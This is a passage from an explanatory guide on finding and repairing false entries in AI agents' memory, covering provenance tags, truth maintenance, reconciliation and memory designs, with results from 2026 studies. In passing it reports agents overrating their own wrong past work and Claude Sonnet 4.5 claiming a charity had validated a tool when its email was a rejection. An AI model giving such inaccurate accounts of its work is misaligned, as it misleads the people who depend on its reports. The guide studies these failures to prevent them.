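| h | Add up the cost of actions based on false entries, then divide by the total number of days those entries stood | Leaving out work that the agent stopped doing |

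The best published figure for e is the 8 to 9 percent of decisions and open tasks that were wrong in Min and Chen's sample. That is about four times the 2 percent in the illustration, and would shorten the best checking interval to about three days. Plans and decisions are probably wrong more often than copied account numbers, so an operator should estimate e separately for each kind of entry.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 4 of 200 sampled entries are false, the share of false entries overall could plausibly be between 0.5 and 5 percent. With the same costs as before, the best interval between checks could then be anywhere from 4 to 12 days.

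The agent's own model is a poor judge of the sample. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that agents grading their own past work overrated wrong answers. Stronger judges were more accurate, but their mistakes still correlated with the agent's. An operator who relies on such a judge will probably underestimate e. The estimate of c may be too high, because the errors the judge recognizes are also the ones the agent is most likely to correct.

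Planting known errors in a copy of the memory avoids this problem, since the operator knows which entries are false. The test also needs a control, because answers can go wrong for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues examined 267 answers that became wrong after they planted an error. Restoring the original fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55, about a fifth of the total, had changed by chance or also went wrong after a harmless edit, so the planted error did not cause them.

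The hardest quantity to estimate is r. Wang and colleagues report how often new rules were harmful when the agent had seen a harmful older rule, but they warn that their coefficient is neither a growth factor nor a count of the harmful rules that each older one produces. It doesn't account for how many rules the agent writes in a day, or whether the agent would have written the new harmful rule without seeing the old one. A more direct method is to start several pairs of runs from the same memory, then plant a false entry in one run of each pair and make a harmless edit in the other. After a few days, the difference in the number of new false entries within each pair gives an estimate of r. This is expensive, but even a rough estimate is useful if it shows whether r is clearly below c.

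### Where the model fails

The model assigns every false entry the same daily harm, but the actual harm varies widely. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a planted distortion did far more damage when no other record held the right answer. So it makes sense to check an entry more often if it is the only record of something that would be expensive to get wrong, such as a payment.

Errors also cluster, as Min and Chen's failed runs did. An average of 0.4 errors a day may mean five false entries in one afternoon and none for the next twelve days. An extra check after a tool failure, an unfamiliar task or a change of supplier may find more errors than the next scheduled check.

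The most serious problem is that r isn't constant. The more false records a model reads, the more likely it is to write another. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models a store of ten records about an invented fact, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the harness drew eight records at random, the model answered a question from them, and the harness added the answer to the store. The harness never deleted any records.

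In 220 runs, 173 stores ended up more than half false, 39 less than a third false, and only eight in between. A small difference could decide the outcome. In two runs of Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run, it answered correctly anyway and went on to write the truth 148 times out of 150. In the other, it copied the false value, which it wrote 146 times. An average over such runs describes hardly any of them, so an operator who tests several copies of an agent should look at each result separately.

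The researchers also replaced 15 of the 150 answers with correct ones, at different points in the run. Without the replacements, 47 percent of the stores ended up mostly false. The share was 40 percent when the correct answers came at the end, 33 percent when they were evenly spaced and 20 percent when they came first. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the ranking was the same in a larger series. With 45 correct answers, the share fell to 7 percent if they came first and stayed at 47 percent if they came last.

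Almost all the records in these stores were false at the start, which should not be the case for a new agent's memory. The way the harness retrieves records also matters. When stores began 10 percent false, 53 percent of them ended up mostly false with random retrieval, compared with 3 percent when the harness searched by similarity. But when stores began 90 percent false, similarity search did worse than random retrieval, and all the stores that used it ended up mostly false.

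Early checks are therefore probably worth more than the formula suggests, because they can remove false entries before the agent builds on them. The shop's operator could check daily for the first week, then move towards the six-day interval, and return to daily checks whenever a check reveals several related errors.

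## How to mark each entry with its source

If the shop's operator discovers that the supplier has no Tuesday round, they can delete that line from the memory file quickly, but finding everything the agent concluded from it takes longer, because an entry such as "Keep a week's supply of coffee" doesn't mention Tuesdays. Source tags make the search possible. A tag is a set of fields stored with an entry that record where it came from and what it is based on. Engineers call this information "provenance".

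### What a tag contains

The agent originally wrote, "The supplier delivers on Tuesdays." In a later session, it can't tell whether it saw a timetable, heard this from someone or guessed. With tags, the note becomes two entries, one for what the agent observed and one for what it inferred.

| Field | Entry 12 | Entry 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Coffee arrived on Tuesday 3 March | The supplier may deliver on Tuesdays (one delivery so far) |
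| Basis | Observed | Inferred |
| Evidence | Log line 2041, output of the delivery tool | None beyond entry 12 |
| Written by | Shop agent, session 9, 3 March, 10:15 | Shop agent, session 9, 3 March, 10:16 |
| Rests on | No other entry | Entry 12 |
| Lapses | Never | At the next delivery, or on 31 March |

The basis is "observed" if a tool returned the fact, "told" if a person or another agent claimed it, and "inferred" if the agent worked it out. A customer's e-mail shows only what the customer wrote, so its contents belong under "told".

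The evidence field points to a line in a log that the agent can't edit. If the agent has only part of a source, the tag should also record that it is incomplete. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that models confidently add up an incomplete list of figures unless a tag marks it as incomplete.

"Rests on" lists only the entries that give the agent a reason for this one, not everything that influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, points out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything.

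An entry that lapses can stay in the file, but the agent has to recheck it before relying on it. Entry 12 never lapses, because it will always be true that coffee arrived that day. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also recommends recording the version of whatever the entry describes and a list of outstanding checks.

Developers who want other software to read their tags can use PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It describes entities, activities, agents and the relations between them. For example, entry 13 would be an entity derived from entry 12, session 9 would be the activity that produced it, and the shop agent would be the responsible agent.

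### Truth maintenance

Programs kept track of their reasons long before language models existed. In 1979 Jon Doyle, then at MIT, described a truth maintenance system, which records why a reasoning program believes each thing it believes. As *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains, every belief has a status, IN if the program currently accepts it and OUT if it doesn't. Each belief also has justifications, which are combinations of other beliefs that support it. The rule is roughly

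b is IN if and only if at least one justification of b holds

A justification holds when every belief it needs is IN. It can also require that some belief be OUT, which lets a program assume something until it learns otherwise. Beliefs can't justify each other in a circle, so a customer's e-mail that only repeats what the agent told them doesn't count as a justification.

Suppose the shop agent has built three more entries on entry 13. On Wednesday 18 March a tool reports another coffee delivery.

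| Entry | Justification | Status after 18 March |
|---|---|---|
| 13. The supplier may deliver on Tuesdays | Entry 12, and no recorded delivery on another day | OUT |
| 14. Place coffee orders on Mondays | Entry 13 | OUT |
| 15. Keep a week's supply of coffee | Entry 14 | OUT |
| 16. Have someone at the door on Tuesday mornings | Entry 13, or else the milk supplier's timetable | IN |

1. The agent records the Wednesday delivery as a new observation.
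2. Entry 13 needed the absence of any such delivery, so its only justification fails and it goes OUT.
3. Entry 14 rested on entry 13 alone and goes OUT.
4. Entry 15 rested on entry 14 alone and goes OUT, although a search for "Tuesday" would never have found it.
5. Entry 16 loses one justification but keeps the other, since the milk still comes on Tuesdays.

Entry 12 stays IN because the delivery of 3 March did take place. OUT means only that no recorded reason still supports the entry. A week's supply of coffee may still be sensible, and if the agent finds another reason for it, the entry becomes IN again. Retraction doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as placing a late order.

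In Doyle's kind of system, the program works with one set of assumptions at a time. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-Based TMS*, developed a version that labels each belief with every set of assumptions sufficient to support it, so that incompatible sets can exist side by side. Let T be the assumption that the first delivery was typical and M the assumption that the milk timetable is current. The labels are then

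entries 13, 14 and 15: {T}; entry 16: {T}, {M}

The operator looks for entries with a set that doesn't contain T, because those entries would survive if T were false. Only entry 16 has such a set. The operator can do the same for each assumption before anyone knows whether it is true, to see which one supports the most entries and should be checked first.

Following the links takes little computing time. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which applies the method to conversations, reports less than a microsecond per retraction. Getting the links is harder. Doyle's system received them from a program that drew inferences step by step, whereas a language model writes a conclusion in ordinary prose and may not mention the reasons.

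### Withdrawing what a failed entry supported

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can write usable links itself. In one of their simulated histories, an agent verifies a software library. The library passes because a component it uses passes, and the component passes because its signing key is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that, asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory records that the library passed, which was true when the agent wrote it, and nothing in the request connects the library with the key.

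The Tether design adds a field to each such record that lists the exact versions of the things the record depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything a record depends on has failed, the program changes "passed" to "not settled", and the agent has to check again. The table gives the results for almost 3,000 items that users asked to publish.

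| Memory design | Items published although something they rested on had failed (%) | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, check everything | 0 | 1.00 |
| Facts without links | 61.9 | 0.27 |
| Facts with links (Tether) | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Facts without links, all cancelled after any failure | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.2 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, an existing memory system | 8.9 | 0.86 |

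The comparison between the second and third rows is strong evidence that the links help, because the two designs otherwise used the same retrieval and nearly the same instructions. A-Mem was fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most things anyway. When the researchers showed the agent the records behind each verdict and left the reasoning to it, the share of unsafe publications rose to 2.6 percent, so it is better to have software follow the links.

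*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces IN and OUT with four states. Suppose an agent has recorded that a hotel has rooms, concluded from this that the hotel suits a trip, and decided to book it. When the hotel sells out, the record becomes "superseded", the conclusion "needs verification" and the decision "historical only". Unrelated entries stay "active". PACMI answered 99 percent of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best alternative.

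That result is weak evidence that the links help, however, because human annotators supplied them and most of the gain came from a separate step that looks for outdated assumptions in the question. When the researchers stopped PACMI from following links, its errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The test gives clearer evidence against overwriting. A design that rewrote old entries in place answered only 42 percent of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which keeps the old text, answered all of them correctly. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a commercial service that also keeps the old version of a fact, along with the original messages, but replaces it with the newer version in search results.

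### When two entries disagree

A date alone doesn't settle which of two conflicting entries to believe. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on long simulated conversations with three kinds of conflict. In the first kind, the user's situation had changed and the later statement was right. In the second, a later remark wrongly contradicted a stable fact. In the third, both statements were true under different conditions. For example, the user might prefer one drink at work and another at home.

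| System | Changed facts (% correct) | False contradictions (% correct) | Conditions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36 | 26 | 71 |
| LangMem | 50 | 19 | 16 |
| Letta | 40 | 22 | 84 |
| MemOS | 38 | 44 | 84 |
| Mem0 | 12 | 19 | 77 |
| Memobase | 41 | 42 | 24 |

LangMem was the best at keeping up with changes and among the worst at resisting false contradictions, as expected of a system that favours the latest statement. MemOS had the highest average, though one of the researchers works for the company that makes it. Finding the right entry also did not guarantee a right answer. For changed facts, LangMem had the correct memory among its top three results 78 percent of the time but answered correctly only half the time.

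Tao and colleagues recommend storing the time, the source and the conditions with each fact. They did not test this, but the errors suggest why each field matters. In the shop, "The supplier delivers within two working days" and "The supplier needs a week" could both be correct if the second applies only to December.

### Going back to the original run

The evidence field matters most for inferred rules. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, gave an agent lessons from its past runs, each linked to a diagnosis of the run and to its full trajectory. The agent could open these files if a lesson lacked detail, came from a failed run or conflicted with another lesson. In a rival system, one lesson was that a household task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp, but the run it came from contradicted this.

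Over eight sets of tasks, the agent's average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons and links. On tasks that it normally solved without memory, it failed 6.5 percent of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5 percent with the links added. A judge model traced 26 of these failures to wrong or inapplicable lessons when the agent had the lessons alone, and 13 when it also had the links. The links may not account for all of the improvement, because the agent that had them also received instructions to consult its sources.

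Developers can use the same kind of record to repair the memory system. *MemTrace* adds code that records the inputs and outputs of every step of storing, updating, retrieving and answering. The linked records form a graph from the user's original message to the wrong answer. In 160 failures that people had already diagnosed, GPT-5.4 identified the faulty step 19 percent of the time when it read the log as one long text, 38 percent when it followed the graph and 46 percent when it searched the individual step records without the links. Following the graph worked better for errors that began when the system wrote or updated its memory.

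Even the best of these methods missed more than half of the faulty steps, but the diagnoses were still useful. When the researchers used them to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, Mem0's score on a test of long conversations rose from 59.1 to 66.7 percent. Rewriting prompts without a diagnosis lowered the score from 59.1 to 44.7 percent.

### What the harness can write without the model

Mem0's updates also sometimes changed an entry's timestamp without changing its content, which makes an old fact look newly confirmed. The harness should therefore fill in the fields it can record directly, such as the timestamp, and stop the model from editing them.

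| Field | What the harness can do alone |
|---|---|
| Written by, and when | Fill in the model, session and time |
| Evidence | Add the log line for text copied from a tool result |
| Basis | Tell copied tool output and messages from text the model composed |
| Rests on | List every entry that was in view, which is usually too many |
| Lapses | Apply a standard period, such as one day for stock levels |

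The harness can also give each message an identifier computed from its content, as Cloudflare does. If the same message arrives twice, the identifiers match and the service doesn't store a duplicate. A reworded copy would get a new identifier, so this catches only exact repeats.

The model has to help fill in the "rests on" field. *MemShift* (2026) warns that neither the list of sources a model read nor the list it cited reliably shows what an entry depends on. The model may have ignored most of what it read, and it may have used knowledge from training that appears in neither list, as Gemini did when it looked for the Tea.

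If the model is unsure about a link, it should usually include it. In the Tether experiments, deleting 5 percent of the links at random raised unsafe publications to 5.8 percent, and deleting 20 percent raised them to 21.2 percent. Adding false links only caused unnecessary checks, at least when the number of checks was unlimited.

An agent can instead look for dependencies after something changes. In *TRACE* (2026), a model scans the memory for entries that a new observation might undermine, and a second step compares each candidate with the original observations. This method doesn't require links to be recorded in advance, but the scan can miss affected entries.

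### How tags fail

*The agent leaves out a link.* In the main Tether experiment, users stated what an item depended on in the same session that the agent verified it. When they stated it in a different session, unsafe publications rose from 0.6 percent to between 9.4 and 22.1 percent. Almost all of these involved a missing link. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, published 30 percent of the affected items even with Tether, because it had not recorded some of the links and some of the failures.

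*The source is real but the agent misreads it.* Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed that Heifer International had validated the agents' tool. A tag on that claim would have pointed correctly to Heifer's e-mail, but a reader would have had to open the e-mail to learn that it was a rejection. In the three simulated worlds where Lee and colleagues measured this, their agent opened a source in only 22 percent of runs on easy tasks and 44 percent on hard ones.

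*Compaction removes the tag.* Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had two Claude models compress notes that gave each claim's standing (its source and certainty) either in brackets or in labelled fields. Haiku 4.5 preserved the standing 30 percent of the time with labelled fields and 14 percent with brackets, while Sonnet 4.5 preserved it 56 percent of the time with labelled fields and 41 percent with brackets. Making the bracketed notes longer didn't help. Labelled fields did worse when two sources disagreed, because the format had room for only one source. The word limits were extremely tight, at most 25 words for eight notes, but the results still suggest that a harness should store tags outside the text it compacts and keep only the entry's number in the summary.

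*Models may ignore the source tag.* In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), agents decided whether to give a user called Alice access to a system. Their memory falsely stated that Alice was an administrator. Attributing the statement to "a user" made little difference to four of the five models. Labelling the record as unreconciled reduced wrong decisions in three models and had no effect on the other two. Models were much more cautious when the statement itself expressed doubt, for example that Alice was "probably" an administrator.

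Hu and Ramachandran found that sources and dates greatly improved a model's choices, which seems to conflict with this result, but their model had two conflicting items to choose between and Kwon's agents had only one. When Kwon added a directory with Alice's true access level, the three models tested made no wrong decisions. Without the directory, an instruction to distrust the memory made agents refuse to decide even when the memory was correct.

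Entry 13 therefore records uncertainty both in the basis field, where a program can find it, and in the words "may" and "one delivery so far", which a model is more likely to take into account. The harness can also block any order or payment based on a lapsed entry until the agent has opened the source.

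## How to check notes against the world and remove errors

A source tag points to the evidence behind an entry, but the world may have changed since that evidence was recorded. The shop agent's entry "Sent both refunds" may cite a real success message from the refund tool, but only the bank account shows whether both payments went through. Reconciliation means comparing entries with an outside source of truth and correcting the differences.

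### Reconciliation, step by step

Bookkeepers reconcile cash as a matter of routine. They keep their own record of every payment and regularly compare it with the bank's statement. An agent or its operator can treat notes the same way:

1. *Choose the entries.* Start with those that would cost the most if they were wrong.
2. *Name an outside source for each.* Use the bank account for cash, a count of the shelves for stock, the sent-mail folder for e-mails, the file system for saved reports and a test run for repaired software.
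3. *Compare line by line.* Two errors can cancel out in a total.
4. *Explain each difference, then correct it.*
5. *Record the check.* Note the date, the source, the result and anything still open.

Suppose the shop agent's notes give a cash balance of $2,460, while the bank's figure is $2,392.

| | Agent's notes | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Balance before the check | $2,460 | $2,392 |
| Card sales still on their way to the account | | + $120 |
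| Refund that the bank rejected | + $40 | |
| Bank fee missing from the notes | − $15 | |
| Coffee invoice of $69, noted as $96 | + $27 | |
| Corrected balance | $2,512 | $2,512 |

The agent could have removed the $68 difference by copying the bank's figure into its notes, but the notes would not have shown that a customer was still waiting for $40. The bank's figure was also incomplete, because the card sales had not arrived yet.

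The agent then writes, "Reconciled with the bank on Friday 13 March. One refund of $40 unpaid. Card sales of $120 due by Monday." If the $120 is still missing at the next check after Monday, the delay no longer explains it.

### Which entries deserve a check

A check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does, so the same entry may need a check before one action and not before another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can use it to post routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

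Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the address is wrong. A check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Not shipping costs $20 in lost business. If L is the loss from sending the parcel to a wrong address, the expected costs in dollars are

ship without checking: 0.1L

check first: 1 + 0.01L + 3.60

don't ship: 20

The term 0.01L covers the 1 percent chance that the address is wrong and the check confirms it anyway. The $3.60 covers the 18 percent chance that the check contradicts the address and the agent gives up the sale. These terms hold for losses between $40 and $1,640. Shipping without a check is cheapest if L is below about $51, and checking first is cheapest from there to $1,540. Above $1,540, the check is too unreliable to justify shipping, so the agent should decline or find a better source.

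Wang and colleagues built a system on this principle and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulation with tools for messages, contacts and phone settings. The system approved no harmful actions there, and its checks cost 34 percent less than those of a fixed policy with the same information. A policy of checking everything cost even more than the fixed policy and approved harmful actions in 24 percent of cases, probably because some facts had no working check. The results were weaker in AppWorld, where a simpler version of the system approved harmful actions in 8 percent of cases. Agents there also finished fewer tasks, 28 percent compared with 35.5 percent when they never checked.

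### When to check

| When | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At writing | Stops an error before the agent builds on it | The fact may change later |
| At compaction | The full history is still available | Shows whether the summary fits the history, not whether the history is right |
| At the start of a session | The context is nearly empty | Some of the checked entries will never matter |
| Before an irreversible action | The stakes are known | Earlier decisions may already rest on the error |

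In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to check notes as they are written. After each task, a separate curator agent decided what to store. In one version, the curator could query the live database but not change it. The agents answered 40 questions about a database whose structure changed without notice halfway through. They got 39 percent right without memory, 70 percent with unchecked memory and 73 percent with checked memory. The last two figures are too close to show that checking raised accuracy, but the stored entries show how it can help. A curator without database access kept an entry with a table's old name, while the curator with access recorded the new name.

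Less evidence supports checking notes at the start of a session. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), a field report from a two-person calligraphy business with about a dozen agents, recommends these checks because an agent usually writes its closing notes when its context window is nearly full. The report presents this as a theory, but the agent that writes the closing notes also knows the most about the session.

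#### Slipstream

Once an agent works from a summary, its behaviour is no longer a good test of that summary. If the summary lacks a fact, the agent's later steps will fit the summary and look reasonable. The *Slipstream* system, by Chen and colleagues, avoids this by delaying the switch:

1. When the history reaches the threshold, a model starts writing the summary while the agent keeps working from the full history.
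2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken two to four more steps on average, none of them influenced by it.
3. A judge model compares the summary with these steps. It scores whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts that the agent used.
4. If the score is at least 7 out of 10, the agent switches to the summary, with the new steps added. If not, a model first repairs the part that the judge objected to.

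In one coding task, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary described the task as removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. An agent with the full history would have left the second file alone and started testing, and a judge could have seen that these actions didn't fit the summary. Comparing actions with the summary can also reveal omissions, which don't contradict the history but become visible when the agent with the full history uses the missing fact.

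With two small open-weight models, *Slipstream* raised success at fixing software bugs by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points and at web research by 1.3 to 4.6 points, compared with ordinary compaction. Runs also took 11 to 40 percent less time. When Chen and colleagues kept the parallel summarizing but left out the judge, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary compaction, so the gain came from the judge's check. Even judges with 2 or 3 billion parameters raised bug-fixing success by 4.8 to 9.8 points.

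About 12 percent of the errors in the coding tasks first appeared after the agent had switched, too late for the judge to catch them. As with *RECAP*, a summary that preserves an earlier misreading can also pass the judge's check.

### Who or what should check

A script is the best choice when the comparison is exact, as with a bank balance or a file that should exist. A model is more useful when the source needs interpreting, for example to recognize that a charity's polite email is a rejection. People are slow and expensive, but they can count the coffee on the shelf or call the supplier.

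Having the agent's own model check its notes is the cheapest method, but it is unreliable. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) asked a model five times how well the source text supported each new fact, and stored the fact only if the average score was high enough. In long conversations where half of the test facts were false, this cut the false share of stored facts to 34 percent, but the model also rejected 42 percent of the true facts. The method worked much better on short, unambiguous texts, where only 1.2 percent of stored facts were false. On those texts, asking ten times instead of once raised precision by at most two points.

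Reflecting on its notes gives an agent no new evidence, so the agent can keep justifying a plan based on an outdated map in its memory, as *GLOVE* (2026) describes.

### Why a written rule is not a check

The operator could add a line to the memory file: "Look at the bank account before telling a customer that a refund has arrived." The harness will include this line in the model's context, but the model still has to recognise when it applies.

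The goal for agents in the AI Village on 25 May 2026 was to improve their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 had a stored rule to look for its own earlier message before sending feedback to a colleague, but it had not followed the rule and had sent duplicates. According to AI Digest's model-written account, it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" and that it had to turn them into steps it takes at fixed points. GPT-5.5 wrote a script, pre_send_chat.py, that blocks duplicate messages by requiring a short note with four fields before each message is sent.

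The account gives no figures on whether this reduced duplicates. The agents also couldn't change their harness, so the script presumably still ran only when GPT-5.5 called it. An operator can make the check mandatory by building it into the tool, so that the shop agent can't send a refund confirmation until a script has found the payment in the bank account.

*It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) reports how often the calligraphy business's written rules failed. AI models sorted about 1,900 failures from some 4,000 recorded conversations. The agent lacked the relevant rule in less than 3 percent of these failures. In 19 cases, agents had started to work out something the team already knew. A person caught 14 of these cases, automatic checks caught five and the written rules caught none.

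That comparison is biased against the rules, as a later correction to the report states. The 19 cases came from a search for messages in which the person corrected an agent, so they could not include mistakes that a rule had prevented. When the business replayed old failures, its strongest model repeated them 9 percent of the time without the rule and 3 percent with it. Rules help, but a mechanical block can be more reliable. Written warnings that a web tool invented the contents of PDF files failed three times, and the problem ended when the business blocked the tool from opening PDFs.

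### Repairing memory and conversation

Suppose the shop agent wrongly told a customer that her refund had gone out. The error can return through the agent's memory, or through the customer's next e-mail if she mentions the refund and the agent relies on what she says.

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao and colleagues separated these two paths. They prepared a correct and a false version of one answer in a simulated conversation. The program that updates the memory received one version, and a model playing the user received either the same version or the other one, then asked the next question. In the four resulting conversations, the error was absent, only in memory, only in what the user saw, or in both. Comparing the other three with the error-free conversation shows how much each path contributes.

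The researchers then let the error enter through both paths and repaired it before the third turn after the mistake. They measured how much more often the model gave the false answer to direct questions about the fact than in the error-free conversation.

| What they restored | Extra false answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 |
| The conversation | 12.9 |
| The memory | 5.3 |
| Both | 0.3 |

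Repairing the memory helped more than repairing the conversation, probably because the model used the memory at every turn, while the conversation mattered mainly when a later question raised the error again. How much each matters depends on the kind of error. In the model used for this test, false preferences persisted mostly through memory, while false plans and routines depended more on the user's follow-up questions.

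The repair test used one small model and one memory design. The researchers also had a clean copy of everything to restore, which an operator has only if the harness saved one before the error. Without a clean copy, the safest repair is to start a new session from corrected notes and tell the customer about the mistake.

### The order of repair

Deleting the note "Sent both refunds" doesn't delete the conclusions the agent drew from it and stored elsewhere. The latest summary may contain "No customers are waiting for money", and the agent may have stored a rule that a success message from the refund tool means the bank has paid. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted or corrected entries in six existing memory systems, or changed a tool that entries relied on. Afterwards, 70 to 94 percent of the affected material was still available to the agent.

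Their method withdraws everything affected before it repairs anything. Applied to the shop, with two steps added for what happened outside the memory, the order is:

1. *Withdraw.* Keep the false entry and everything derived from it out of the agent's context. The dependency records show what to include.
2. *Correct the original entry* from the outside source: "One refund sent, one rejected by the bank."
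3. *Rebuild the derived entries,* starting with those closest to the original. Use only the corrected entry and other valid evidence.
4. *Test each rebuilt entry.* Return it to use only if it passes and everything it rests on is back in use.
5. *Repair the conversation.*
6. *Put right what the agent did.* Look at the account once more in case someone has already paid the refund, then pay it and write to the customer.

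If the agent corrected the original entry first and left the entries derived from it in view, it could copy the error back from the summary. The agent can withdraw derived entries without deleting them, since some may have other support. *Stashbird* (2026) keeps entries that have other support and holds back outdated summaries until it has regenerated them.

Much of the withdrawn material may never be restored. In one set of tool-use tests, Zhao and colleagues could rebuild at most 49 percent of the repairable entries after a correction and 25 percent after a deletion. The method also depends heavily on complete links. When the researchers removed 1 percent of the links at random, 18 percent of the affected entries stayed in use.

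When an agent compacts its notes into a summary, it rarely records which events each sentence came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that this removes the information needed to trace and repair an error. Without it, the operator can still return to a copy of the memory from before the error and add back only what the log supports.

Outdated copies need to be removed too. In the calligraphy business, a corrected fact appeared in three places, but an agent followed an outdated line that was still visible elsewhere. The business now removes every outdated copy in the same edit as the correction. It also learned to move lasting lessons out of a file before emptying it, because nobody notices later that they are gone.

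### Claims with no outside source

The agent can't find out from an account or folder why the bank rejected the refund, or whether a customer will come back. It can sometimes test an explanation by checking its consequences, as with the network tests that ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in an adversary. If the agent thinks the customer's account number was wrong, it can ask her for the number and compare it with the one it used. It can check a note about a preference or a promise with the person concerned.

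When neither works, the entry should remain a guess with an expiry date, and the agent should prefer actions it can undo. For example, it can order a small amount of a new coffee to see whether customers like it. Wang and colleagues' system declines the action if it is expensive and irreversible. A human operator may know something that the agent can't look up.

### When the check is wrong

An outside source can be out of date, like the bank's record of the card sales, or cover less than the agent needs to check. The sent-mail folder shows that an e-mail was sent, but not that it arrived or that its contents were true. The record of a check should therefore state what the agent compared. Zhang and Li warn that users may mistake filtered memory for verified fact, even though the filter only compared each entry with a source that could itself be wrong.

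When most entries are true, even an accurate check can flag more true entries than false ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are false, and a check flags 90 percent of the false entries and 5 percent of the true ones. It will flag 18 false entries and 49 true ones. An agent that changed every flagged entry could damage more entries than it repaired. In the calligraphy business, only about one in eight alarms from the checks on new documents was genuine, and the business knowingly accepts this. An agent should check a flagged entry again, against a different source if possible, before changing it.

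## How to choose a memory design for a long run

How the harness stores an agent's memory largely determines how many errors an operator has to repair and whether there is a clean copy to restore. Agents on long runs have used several designs, which can be compared by what the harness stores, who rewrites it, what is always in the model's context and whether the original log is still available. These choices affect how an error enters the record, how it spreads and what can end it.

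### The AI Village: add a note, rewrite when the file is full

Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, describes the loop in which the Village's agents work:

1. *Start.* The harness gives the model the staff's instructions, the agent's whole memory file, recent chat messages and the agent's own latest actions.
2. *Act.* The agent takes one action at a time, such as a click or a chat message, and sees the result.
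3. *Write.* After about 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to note everything it wants to remember from the current session.
4. *Append.* The harness adds this note to the end of the memory file, leaves the older text as it was, and starts a new session.
5. *Rewrite.* If the file has grown past a maximum length, the agent has to rewrite all of it in a shorter form. The staff encourage it to keep as much as it can, and the harness rejects a version that is far too short.

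On 25 May 2026, the staff gave the agents a day to improve their memories, and the agents learned that the harness enforces a minimum length. According to the model-written summary from AI Digest, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its file from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, but the harness rejected the rewrite because it had fewer than the required 7,500 characters, roughly 1,200 words. The minimum applies only to these forced rewrites, which is why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier been able to save a file of 6,486 characters.

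Between rewrites, a false line stays in the file word for word. During a rewrite, the agent may drop it, correct it or make it sound more certain. The minimum length keeps an agent from losing nearly everything at once, but it doesn't protect any particular line. Binksmith mentions that an agent sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

Keeping as much as possible at each rewrite also means rewriting more often, because the file soon fills up again. Suppose the maximum is 15,000 characters and each session adds 500. An agent that cuts its file to 7,500 characters rewrites it every 15 sessions, or four times in 60, while one that cuts it only to 14,000 rewrites it every second session, or 30 times. If a caveat has a 90 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving all 60 sessions is 66 percent in the first case and 4 percent in the second. The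 real gap is probably smaller, because a deeper cut is more likely to remove any given caveat.

### A short file that points to an archive

On the same day in May, several agents independently switched to a different design. They moved most of their notes to GitHub, a site for storing code and documents, and kept only a short "bootloader" in the memory file with directions for finding them. According to the summary, Claude Opus 4.5 cut its file by 93 percent, to 500 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its file by 95 percent, to 823 words. Both files are shorter than 7,500 characters, so neither could have come from a forced rewrite.

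Claude Opus 4.7 split its principles into a file of seven rules to read every session and a file of the failures behind them to consult when needed. It also wrote tests to check whether it could find its own notes, and these caught defects. Claude Opus 4.6 built a scanner that found more than 118 stored items across ten of the agents' archives.

With older notes in a GitHub archive, the model sees fewer old statements, so fewer false ones can mislead it. GitHub also keeps earlier versions that an operator can compare. But the agent has to decide to open the archive, and Asterisk found that the Village's agents seldom returned to their records. Leaving the archive unread limits the harm from false notes, but it also means the agent misses any corrections stored there.

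Even an agent that searches the Village's history sees only another model's answer, not the log itself. That answer is a new summary, which can contain new mistakes.

A harness that chooses which memory entries to load can still leave out the one the agent needs if it chooses too early. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes a system that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected six entries before it had seen the task. When a puzzle came back, the right rule was among those six in only 40 of 154 cases.

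A middle course is to keep an index in the agent's context. *Memex(RL) and the Memory We Already Run* (2026) describes an agent that works from a short summary and a list of where to find the full details, with the raw evidence kept in an outside store. Its developers trained the model to manage this memory. The Village's agents received no such training for their archives, which may partly explain why they neglected them.

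### Vending-Bench: a moving window and optional notes

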